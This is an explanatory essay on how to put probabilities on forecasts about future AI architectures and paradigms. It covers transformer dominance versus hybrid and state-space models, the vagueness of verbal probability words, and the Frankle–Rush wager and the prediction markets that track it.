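# Putting probabilities on forecasts about future AI architectures and paradigms

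## What a forecast about an AI paradigm claims

A forecast about an AI paradigm is a prediction about which kind of AI system will lead the field or reach some milestone first, rather than how capable AI will become or how soon. Two examples are "Transformers will still be the best language models in 2027" and "large language models will never become AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across almost all cognitive tasks, though many forecasters write their own definitions.

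Some forecasters assign probabilities to claims like these. Others think the claims are too vague for that, or that nobody has the evidence to choose a number. To follow the dispute, a reader needs a rough idea of how the systems differ, what a probability means for a one-off event, and which claim a given forecaster is making.

### Architectures and paradigms

An architecture is the design of a model's computation: what the model calculates from its input, in what order, and how the results combine. An engineer can read it off the code. A paradigm is a broader approach to building AI, and no code settles where one ends and the next begins. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science, who used it for the shared concepts and methods within which a science does its ordinary work, and the economist Giovanni Dosi later carried it over to technology. In talk about AI it can cover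 anything from neural networks in general to this year's way of training chatbots. From broad to narrow, the usual candidates are:

1. Neural networks: programs made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights.
2. Deep learning: neural networks with many layers, which learn their own features from large amounts of data. In an image model the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, without a programmer writing a rule for either.
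3. Transformers: one architecture within deep learning, dating from 2017, which relies mainly on an operation called attention (explained below).
4. Large language models, or LLMs: very large networks that learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Most are transformers, though nothing in the definition requires it.
5. Language models with reinforcement learning and tools: LLMs that developers train further by rewarding outputs that score well, and then connect to things like a web browser or a code interpreter.

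The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that most leading general-purpose models are transformers. It also finds that earlier gains came largely from making models bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the first stage and from using more computing power when the models are run. Two observers can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the paradigm has changed. One can call models that reason step by step before answering a new paradigm, and the other can call them the old one because they are still transformers.

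In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dates a similar series of advances: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots shaped by human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. He suggests reading the list as an evolutionary tree, in which any two AI systems have a last common ancestor. Whether AGI needs a new paradigm then becomes a question of how far back the last common ancestor of AGI and today's chatbots lies.

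According to Alexander, the well-known sceptic Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Gary Marcus, another well-known sceptic, expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Both think AGI needs a new paradigm, but Marcus expects a much bigger change from current methods.

The tree is a helpful picture with one flaw. Branches of a tree do not grow back together, and AI architectures do.

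### Attention and its rivals

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, attention computes how relevant the other available tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion. A recurrent network reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary of what came before, called a state. A state-space model also keeps a fixed-size state, but takes its update rule from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in a form that allows parallel training. A hybrid model combines attention layers with layers of another kind.

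*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removes recurrence altogether, and tested it on machine translation. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the tradeoff. A recurrent network must compute its states in order, which makes the work hard to run in parallel. A transformer avoids this constraint, but it compares all pairs of positions, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

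Recurrent and state-space layers need less compute than attention layers, but once they merge a token into their state, they can no longer retrieve it separately. A hybrid model keeps some attention layers for exact retrieval and uses layers that need less compute for much of the remaining work.

Hybrids have spread quickly. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compiled 59 model releases from 14 major families and could classify 58 of them. They classified as hybrids none of the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to 22 September. But they chose the releases by hand, and they define "hybrid" more broadly than usual, including models that alternate two kinds of attention.

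Their second list, which is more informative, covers eleven of the strongest open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) as of the same day. Five of the eleven use recurrent layers, at about three for every attention layer, but all eleven keep some way to look up individual tokens. Whoever writes the forecast question has to decide whether a model with that mix of layers counts as a transformer, because the engineering does not settle it.

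### The vocabulary of forecasts

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses "degree of confidence" as a synonym. If someone has a credence of 0.8 that a transformer will top a certain leaderboard next January, they think this is four times as likely to happen as not.

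A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. For claims A and B, where B has a probability above zero,

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "AGI arrives before 2050" and 45% to "AGI arrives before 2050 and uses deep learning". Her probability that AGI uses deep learning, given that it arrives before 2050, is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. Both 45% and 75% accurately report her view, but quoting either one without saying whether it assumes that AGI arrives before 2050 will mislead people.

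Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast question came out yes or no. Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, has a market called *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* use a transformer-like architecture. Its author requires multi-head self-attention (several attention operations side by side) at the model's core, goes on to list permitted modifications, and reserves the choice of the "most capable" model to the author's own judgement. Criteria are often thinner than that. In the comments under another Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, one trader had to ask whether Mamba, a well-known state-space model, is a transformer. ("SOTA" is short for state of the art.)

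Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty separate claims about next year's AI models, about fourteen should come true. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome. This makes it hard to judge for the big events in AI, which are rare.

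### Three kinds of claim

Dominance claims, that a named architecture will lead on a given date, are the most concrete. They can be checked against benchmarks when the date arrives, and the answer does not depend on AGI. Metaculus, a site where people enter probabilities without staking money, opened the question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* in May 2024. It is about whether transformers will lead on the majority of language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In an undated copy of the page, the forecast is 98%, from 19 forecasters. Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a wager on nearly the same proposition, and Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* mirrors their wager in play money.

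A first-AGI claim is about what kind of system the first AGI will be. Matthew Barnett posed a question of this type on Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In a copy from about October 2024, 267 forecasters had answered, again with no money at stake. Their median was 95% and their mean was 84.8%. The mean is about ten points lower because a minority gave far lower probabilities than the rest, which the median doesn't show. Both figures are conditional on AGI being built, so a person who doubts that anyone will ever build it can give the same answer as one who expects it next year.

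A sufficiency claim says that an existing approach, scaled up or modestly extended, is enough to reach AGI. One example is "Language models with more computing power and more reinforcement learning will get to AGI without another insight as large as deep learning." People who make the familiar objection that LLMs can never be AGI are denying a sufficiency claim. These claims are the hardest kind to pin down because they concern what an approach could do if people pushed it far enough. Failure to reach AGI by 2035 would be evidence against such a claim but wouldn't refute it, since a defender can always say the approach needs more scale.

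It is a mistake to switch between the three claims, as people do in conversation, because one can be true while another is false in almost every combination. Transformers may lead every benchmark on 1 January 2027 while the first AGI, in 2040 say, uses a different architecture. Hybrids may overtake pure transformers just because they process long documents more efficiently. That would make a forecast of transformer dominance false without making LLMs a less likely route to AGI, since a hybrid can be a language model too. Or language models might be able to reach AGI with another decade of scaling, but a more efficient design gets there sooner. LeCun's position, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, makes sense only if the claims are kept separate, because he can then accept "the first AGI will use deep learning" and reject "LLMs are enough".

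Some forecasts about AI paradigms imply others. If the first AGI is a scaled-up language model, language models were sufficient to build AGI. Language models are also a part of deep learning, so nobody can coherently be more confident that the first AGI will be a language model than that it will use deep learning. This is the simplest case of a forecast's scope affecting its probability.

### Who uses these forecasts

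Different users need different claims from the list. An AI laboratory planning its next large training run cares about dominance over the next year or two, because changing course is expensive. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the transformer's rivals, points out that the tools and infrastructure around transformers are mature, which makes switching costly even where a rival works well. One Manifold trader bet on transformers for a similar reason, doubting that laboratories would risk a large training run on a new architecture.

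A sufficiency claim is more useful to a research funder who must choose between enlarging current systems and backing an unproven alternative. If scaling is enough, the alternative can at best achieve the same result for less money.

Forecasts about AI paradigms matter to safety researchers because many of their methods are designed for a particular kind of model. A technique for inspecting attention can't be used on a state-space layer, which has no attention. A monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is useful only while models reason in readable text. For someone deciding whether to spend five years on such a method, the first-AGI claim matters most, and a credence of 50% would justify a different portfolio of work than a credence of 95%. Policymakers mostly receive forecasts about capabilities. Those in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developed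 with the Forecasting Research Institute, concern what AI will be able to do and don't specify its design.

### Three views on putting a number on it

Experts often make these forecasts in words, without probabilities. Fichtl and colleagues write that full attention is "likely to remain central for the foreseeable future" at the frontier, and they see hybrids "catching up fast". When they checked a public leaderboard on 2 October 2025, they knew of no model in its top ten that used an alternative architecture. By 13 May 2026, several new hybrids had climbed as high as the top five in one of its categories. These models combine global attention, which covers the whole text, with sparse forms that need less computation. In a note added to their survey, the researchers took this change as support for their expectations. That is fair, since they expected hybrids to become more competitive. But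 a critic who had predicted the decline of the pure transformer could claim the same evidence, and the words "likely", "central" and "foreseeable" are too vague for either side to object.

People hold three main views on what the forecaster should have done instead. The first is that she should state a number, however rough, because "likely" can mean 55% to one listener and 95% to another. The second is that she should define the claim first, because a probability is of little use until both sides agree on what counts as a transformer, what counts as leading, and who decides. The third is that she should give a range, a set of scenarios or just her reasons rather than a single probability, because nothing we know about future paradigms supports a figure as exact as 70%.

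The disagreement is about four questions. How much does the probability change when only the wording or scope of the claim changes? What could a probability for a paradigm that nobody has described yet be based on? Do explicit numbers help experts who disagree identify what they disagree about? Can anyone score these forecasts afterwards to tell who was right?

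## The case for stating a number

The case for stating a number, however rough, starts from the complaint that words such as "likely" mean different things to different listeners. Several statements common in arguments about AI paradigms show the problem.

### What experts have said in words

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society of AI researchers, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave corporate research. The result that made headlines concerns whether scaling is sufficient to reach AGI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the survey as finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to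 yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

It is unclear whose opinion the 76% represents, because respondents could choose which themes to answer on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI were also optional, the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, who may have chosen the topic because they had views on it.

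It is also unclear what the respondents were doubting. On a strict reading, "scaling up" means using the same methods with more computing power and data, so a respondent who expects AGI from today's methods plus one modest new idea should answer "unlikely". Journalists then described the doubt in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed it to large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* did the same in its headline but referred to "existing AI systems" in the text. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described a question about whether neural networks alone would be enough. A person can doubt that language models will reach AGI and still expect that neural networks will. The answers are also getting old, since the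 panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and "current approaches" now covers more than it did then.

Even if all of that were settled, we still wouldn't know the respondents' credences, and the words allow a wide range. Two invented examples both fit the published result. If the 76% all meant 2% and everyone else meant 50%, the average credence would be about 14%. If the 76% all meant 30% and everyone else meant 70%, it would be about 40%.

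This gap led to an argument in December 2025, when Bouchard's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post used the survey as evidence that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, overrates the chance of AGI arriving soon. A commenter called Mjreard replied that 76% saying "unlikely" was easily compatible with a majority putting the chance at 10% or more, which Mjreard thought was more than enough to justify the movement's work on AI. David Mathers answered that nobody had shown that most experts were above 10%. Mjreard then argued that someone who picks "unlikely" when "very unlikely" and "not sure" are also available probably means more than 10%. (Mjreard gave no source for the "not sure" option.) Mathers replied that people vary a lot in the percentages they attach to such words. Another commenter, Jason, wrote that the survey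 was consistent with a majority being above 10% but did not establish it.

Jason is right. Even if everyone in the other 24% was above 10%, just over a third of the doubters would also have to be above it to make a majority of all respondents. They may have been, but the responses don't show it. Four people spent three days on a question that the survey could have answered by also asking for a percentage.

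Yann LeCun's forecasts raise a different difficulty because he has made several that are easy to confuse. In January 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in Davos that a "new brand or paradigm for AI architectures" would emerge within three to five years. Vulcan Post quotes a stronger remark, in which he gives the current paradigm a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and says that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", meaning LLMs, "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

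LeCun's forecast could be read in three ways. If it predicts only that a new paradigm will emerge, a promising research result in 2028 might satisfy it. If a headline drops his qualifier, it becomes a very bold forecast that LLMs will disappear by about January 2030. With the qualifier, LLMs might survive as part of larger systems, for example by handling conversation while another component does the planning, and somebody would have to decide which component is central. The only hedge is "probably", which applies to the number of years.

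LeCun's later statements are mostly about whether LLMs are sufficient for human-level intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, he said that training LLMs, or training on text alone, would "never" produce it (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He told Wired in 2026 that LLMs were becoming really good at generating code and would probably become more useful still, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) still reported that he considers LLMs a dead end. By then he had a business stake in the answer, having left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that predict what will happen next, including the consequences of their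 own actions.

If LLMs keep getting more useful for writing code, many sensible people will be using them in 2030. So LeCun may have changed his view since January 2025, or he may have meant only the milder claim about the central component. "Never" is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means a probability of zero, but people also say it about things they would give a one in a thousand or a one in twenty chance.

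At Davos in 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, put a probability on when AGI would arrive but not on how it would be built. Kahn reports that he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. His definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires all the cognitive capabilities of humans, up to the creativity of the most celebrated scientists and artists. In a later talk he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI", and listed gaps such as learning from a few examples, learning continuously and long-term memory.

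The "maybe" could mean that he sees a real chance that no breakthrough is needed, or it could be a manner of speaking. A breakthrough in continuous learning could be a new way to train transformers or a replacement for them, so we can't infer from the number of breakthroughs whether language models will survive. The 50% is also ambiguous, because "within the decade" can mean before 2030 or within ten years, though his other estimate, "five to 10 years", fits the second reading better.

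### How people read probability words

People can read very different odds into the same verbal forecast. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gives an example in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who with his own colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

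This anecdote involves one phrase and a small group of people, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But these were professionals who had worked on the text together, and their expertise in the subject evidently didn't stop them from agreeing on a sentence without agreeing on what it predicted.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues later ran controlled tests on the verbal scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each conveyed. Some volunteers could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range printed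 next to the word in the sentence.

Readers interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their interpretations also varied widely and correlated with their views on climate change. Printing the probability range in the sentence brought interpretations closer to the official definitions and to one another, regardless of readers' politics. A follow-up by Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern across 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages.

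These experiments are evidence against relying on agreed definitions of probability words instead of numbers, since the IPCC had already agreed on definitions and published them. Different bodies also define the words differently. On the IPCC's scale "unlikely" covers 0 to 33%. Kent proposed 20 to 40% for "probably not". The directive on analytic standards that US intelligence agencies have used since 2015 puts "unlikely" at 20 to 45%. Mjreard's inference holds on the directive's scale, where every AAAI respondent who answered "unlikely" was above 10%, but on the IPCC's scale a respondent at 3% could have given the same answer.

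This carries over only partly to the AAAI survey, because Budescu's volunteers were members of the public interpreting someone else's sentence, while the AAAI respondents were researchers choosing a word for their own opinion. Still, the volunteers' prior views affected how they interpreted the wording, which should worry anyone who quotes the 76%. If the same holds for AI, an enthusiast for scaling will read "unlikely" as leaving a fair chance, a sceptic will read it as almost no chance, and both will think the survey supports them.

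### What a number makes possible

The most immediate benefit of stating a number is that people can compare forecasts. Kahn's article groups LeCun and Hassabis as experts who assert that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis's list of missing abilities is compatible with an AGI that has a language model at its core, while LeCun's position is not. If one of them gave 60% to "the first AGI will have a language model as its central component" and the other gave 2%, their disagreement would be clear. Similarly, if LeCun had given one percentage in January 2025 and another in 2026, readers could see whether he had changed his mind about how long LLMs would last or had only moved on to a different topic.

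Numbers also let a forecaster check her beliefs against each other. Take someone who thinks that AGI needs exactly two more breakthroughs, that each is "likely" to come within ten years, and that AGI will follow quickly once both are in place. What should she think about AGI within ten years? If the breakthroughs are independent, she multiplies:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second).

If she gives each breakthrough a 90% chance, the chance of both is 81%. At 70% each it is 49%, and at 55% it is about 30%. Most people would call all three inputs "likely", yet they take her from being fairly confident that AGI will arrive to being fairly confident that it won't. Multiplying the numbers also makes explicit her assumption that the breakthroughs are independent, which she could overlook when she said only "likely". If one breakthrough tends to bring the other along, the chance of both is higher than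 the product.

The check also works in the other direction. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to AGI within ten years, but only 5% to reaching it in that time by scaling current approaches. The other 45% has to come from AGI that uses something new, which someone must discover and turn into a working system within ten years. If she also believes that new paradigms usually take two decades to mature, she contradicts herself. The contradiction is easy to miss when she states the same three opinions in words, because "AGI is about as likely as not", "scaling won't do it" and "new paradigms are slow" sound reasonable together.

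The last argument is that decisions need numbers whether or not anyone says them aloud. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on a research programme that will be worth $100 million if scaling current approaches leads to AGI, and nothing if it doesn't. The programme is worth the money, on average, when

p × $100 million > $10 million,

that is, when p is above 10%. A funder who hears only that scaling is "unlikely" to succeed can't tell which side of the line she is on, because the IPCC's range for the word includes both. If she funds the programme anyway, she has acted as though p were above 10%. Stating a number brings that assumption into the open, where a colleague can object to it.

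This is why commenters in the forum thread debated 10% in particular. One of them, Arepo, fairly objected to treating that figure as a fixed cutoff. Even granting Mjreard's 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade, whether the spending is justified depends on what else the money could do, how likely other catastrophes are, and how much probability falls on later decades. This objection is to Mjreard's threshold, though, and answering it requires more numerical estimates.

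### The charge of false precision

Critics reply that a figure like 70% suggests more knowledge than anybody has. Kent heard this from colleagues he called the poets, who thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. Researchers can test part of this claim. If the fine distinctions in people's probabilities carry no information, rounding the probabilities more coarsely should not make them less accurate.

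Friedman, Baker and colleagues ran that test in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants had given numerical probabilities for geopolitical events, such as a particular leader losing office by a set date. The researchers sorted these numbers into the categories of several verbal scales, including one recommended to intelligence analysts, and replaced each number with a single value for its category. They then compared the accuracy of the rounded forecasts with that of the originals.

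The blurred forecasts were consistently less accurate, so at least some of the detail in the original numbers was informative. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities, on the questions with the shortest horizons, or on one way of measuring accuracy. It was larger for the superforecasters, whom the project had picked for their unusually good records.

How much does blurring cost? One common measure of accuracy is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0 and a lower score being better. If a forecaster's honest and well-calibrated probability is p and her audience ends up with q instead, the expected penalty rises by

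(p − q)².

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 65% chance. On the US intelligence scale, that is "likely", which covers 55 to 80%. Replacing her 65% with the midpoint of that range, 67.5%, adds only about 0.0006 to an expected penalty of about 0.23. But if she writes "serious possibility" and her reader takes it to mean 20%, as one of Kent's colleagues did, the misreading adds 0.45², or about 0.20, which nearly doubles the penalty.

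The rounding study measures only the smaller of these two problems. It assumes that everyone translates a word back into the same number, and Budescu's experiments show that they don't. The work on misreading is therefore better evidence for asking LeCun or Hassabis to state a percentage. The rounding study supports the narrower point that asking people for finer distinctions than a seven-word scale allows is worthwhile.

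Even that narrower point may not hold for AI paradigms. The tournament's questions mostly closed within about a year, so the finding that the loss was not confined to short horizons is based on comparing weeks with months. It doesn't cover a claim about what kind of system the first AGI will be in 2040. The forecasters could learn from the outcomes of many questions and could often look up how frequently similar things had happened. Someone forecasting the successor to the transformer gets almost no feedback and has few past cases to go on. The study doesn't show that the difference between 60% and 70% is meaningful on such a question.

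A defender of numbers can accept this and round. "About two in three" is still a number, and so is "somewhere between 50 and 80%, and a week's reading could move me a long way", which also tells the reader how firmly the forecaster holds it. By the formula above, writing 63% when 60% would have done as well adds less than 0.001 to the score. A more serious danger is that a reader mistakes a guess for a measurement and relies on it too heavily, which no comparison of accuracy scores would detect. Such a comparison also wouldn't answer the critics' deeper objection that there may be no sound number to round for a paradigm nobody has yet described.

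## Define the claim first: bets and markets on the transformer

Forecasts about the transformer avoid that objection, because its design has been public since 2017. A forecaster who predicts that transformers will still lead next year can study them and most of their rivals. The difficulty is deciding which models count as transformers, and she needs to do that before she chooses a probability. If she expects hybrids to take over, she might give "transformers will lead" 95% when hybrids count as transformers and 30% when they don't, without changing her view of the field.

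### The wager between Frankle and Rush

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle, then chief scientist of MosaicML, which helps businesses train their own models, took Yes. Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, took No, although he also worked at Hugging Face, a company known for its library of transformer models.

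Rush gave his reasons in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*. He was interested in S4, an early state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. While writing a talk for students on how transformers had changed in five years, he had also concluded that nothing important in the core design was different. Code from 2017 still looked much like current code, and he wondered whether that would hold for another five years.

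He then told the host, Chris Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, gather computing power and build systems, so he guessed they would not risk major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also described a loop in which manufacturers build hardware to suit transformers, which makes transformers more dominant and alternatives harder to explore.

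In Gradient Dissent's interview *Jonathan Frankle*, the host asked Frankle whether researchers would arrive at the transformer again if history ran a hundred times. Frankle answered that something about self-attention was fundamental, though he couldn't say what. Researchers had tried many times to replace it, with varying success, but nothing had supplanted it.

The wager has few stated terms. Rush did not mention a stake when he told the story, and a trader in the Manifold market on the wager complained that the bettors' web page contained no actual details. The proposition also doesn't specify which benchmarks count. Frankle might be hard to satisfy with any benchmark, since he said on the Latent Space podcast in May 2023 that he didn't believe any of the usual evaluation metrics captured what people care about.

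The term "Transformer-like" is also unclear. Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate an output by starting from noise and removing it in repeated steps. Many of them use transformer blocks to do this. Rush wasn't sure whether such a model would count and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Potts pointed out that Rush could lose the bet just by being too generous about what counts.

The Manifold traders had a more pressing need to know whether mixtures of experts count as transformers. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. One trader reported asking Rush, who had replied that such a model is a transformer as long as the experts are. Taken literally, this is a strange test, because in most of these models the experts replace only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and the attention layers are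 unchanged. But Rush evidently meant to count mixtures of experts as transformers. If he had ruled the other way, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, both mixtures of experts, would have counted against Frankle.

The two bettors have been settling the definition in conversation as they go, and one of their rulings is public only because a stranger passed it on. This has worked because they trust each other, but anyone else who forecasts the outcome also has to forecast how they will interpret their own wording.

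### A gap of thirty-four points

Two forecasting sites have run questions on nearly the same proposition, neither with real money. The Metaculus forecast was 72% on 20 October 2024, from 13 forecasters. By 21 September 2025 it was 90%, from 16 forecasters, with the middle half of them between 80% and 96.5%. It reached 98%, from 19 forecasters, by 3 November 2025, and a later copy from Metaculus shows 98% from 20 forecasters.

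Manifold's users, who bet with a play currency called mana, have been much less confident. Their market was at 56% on 17 August 2025, with 126 traders, and at 64% on 19 April 2026, with 129. The August and September 2025 figures are five weeks apart, so news about AI can't explain much of the 34-point difference.

The wording doesn't explain the gap well either. The Manifold market uses the wager's phrase "Transformer-like model", while the Metaculus question uses "transformer models". The looser phrase should make Yes more likely on Manifold, but Manifold's probability is lower.

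Thin trading on Manifold is a better explanation. Between the two dates the market gained three traders and about 2,000 mana of trading, which is twice what Manifold gives a new user to start with. Someone who believed the Metaculus figure of 98% could have bought Yes in April at 64% and expected to make

0.98 / 0.64 − 1,

or about 53%, in under nine months. If the market paid in dollars, people would probably have taken that bet until the price rose. With play money few people bother, so the price can stay wrong for a long time.

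Metaculus has a similar problem. With 16 to 20 forecasters, a few new or revised forecasts can move the figure by several points. The question also seems neglected. One of its listed "key factors" describes PaLM and Megatron, both from 2022 or earlier, as currently in the lead. Another, the computing resources that attention needs for long inputs, is labeled "Increases Likelihood", even though it is the main reason people look for alternatives.

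Comparison with an older question, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which covered December 2025 and had 66 forecasters, also gives reason for caution. On 3 November 2025 it stood at 94%, while the question about January 2027 stood at 98%. Together, the forecasts implied that transformers were more likely to lead in January 2027 than in December 2025. That is possible if transformers lose the lead and regain it, but hardly anyone expects that. A likelier reason is that some people who answered the older question, which opened in July 2020, never updated their forecasts. A year earlier the two figures had been in the expected order, with 85% for December 2025 and 72% for January 2027.

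The crowds may differ in what they think they are forecasting. Suppose a Manifold trader is 98% sure that models with some attention will lead when the bet is settled, but gives only a 65% chance that Rush and Frankle will count those models as transformer-like. Her probability for Yes is 0.98 × 0.65, or about 64%. She would agree with the Metaculus forecasters about AI and disagree only about how Rush and Frankle will rule. There is no evidence that the traders reasoned this way, but most of their comments are questions about what counts as transformer-like.

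Another Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, points in this direction. It was at 15% on 19 April 2026, the same day as the 64% price. The two prices are compatible because transformers would have to lose their lead in most of four areas, including computer vision, to change this market's result, and losing it in language alone would not be enough. But only six people had traded in this market, with 155 mana between them, so the 15% may be little more than one person's opinion.

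### What counts as a transformer

A market by the AI researcher Leo Gao, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, defines the claim more carefully. Gao wrote that he wanted to capture a major paradigm shift, so the answer is No only if the best language model's architecture differs from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from a recurrent network. A model still recognisable as a modified transformer counts as Yes. If evaluations conflict, Gao judges which model is better overall. If it is too close to call, the answer is Yes because no rival has clearly won.

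Traders still had to ask about specific designs. Besides Mamba, they asked about Monarch Mixer, a Stanford design that removes both attention and the feed-forward layers. A question about autoregressive diffusion models got the reply "Probably not" and a request for more detail. On 14 December 2025, less than three weeks before it was due to close, the market stood at 97% with 70 traders. Gao's tie rule had made that an easy forecast, because a rival had to be both radically different and clearly better. A hybrid that only matched the transformer would have produced a Yes.

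The hybrids of 2026 are hard to classify under any definition. A model with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, the usual ratio among recent hybrids, is probably a transformer with modifications under Gao's criteria. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, which was at 28% from 22 traders on 9 May 2026, counts a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as something new if the model is also significantly better than earlier LLMs, so the same hybrid could count against the transformer in that market.

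A third definition depends on how one classifies the recurrent layers. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. Linear attention leaves out the step that turns relevance scores into proportions, so the model can keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. This makes the model a kind of recurrent network.

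Rush turned this into a riddle, quoted in Interconnects' *State-space LLMs* (2023): linear attention is a linear recurrent network, but not every linear recurrent network is linear attention. Names don't settle the classification either. The recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is called Kimi Delta Attention. Someone who goes by the name would classify the whole model as attention, while someone who looks at how the layer stores information would classify most of it as recurrent. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* argues that every autoregressive model, meaning one that generates text a token at a time from the preceding tokens, is in some sense a state-space model. A transformer's state is then its stored record of all the earlier tokens, which grows with the text.

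All of these are reasonable ways to draw the line, so the author of a question should choose one before anyone gives a number.

### Where the wager stands

When Rush gave his interview, a non-transformer at the top of the leaderboards was hypothetical. The first serious candidates came in December 2023. Mamba uses no attention, and StripedHyena-7B, from Together AI, combines parts of transformers with another design. Interconnects judged both comparable in many ways to well-known open models of the time, but listed much that was still unproven, including whether developers could fine-tune them easily.

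Pure transformers kept the lead for some time after that. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka surveyed the notable models from late 2024 onwards and wrote that transformers were still state of the art for text and code. His open-weight examples include DeepSeek V3 and R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, OLMo 2, OpenAI's gpt-oss, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.

Some of the same developers have since released hybrids. Lambert (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, names Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4, and describes a research trend that everyone seems to be adopting at once. Qwen switched its main line from a transformer to a hybrid. Moonshot was more cautious, since Kimi Linear was a smaller release than its flagship K2.

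Hybrids are attractive mostly because they cost less. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes hybrids of attention and Mamba-like layers as a good balance between quality and efficiency, particularly on long texts. A hybrid is also less risky than the major changes Rush guessed laboratories would avoid, because a developer can replace some layers and keep the rest.

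As of 7 October 2026, the wager has 86 days left. If a hybrid that keeps some attention counts as "Transformer-like", Frankle has almost certainly won, because all eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues listed in September keep some way to look up individual tokens. Potts suggested roughly this reading in 2022, when he asked whether Rush would lose if the winning model used the standard form of attention. Rush answered that they would have to figure it out.

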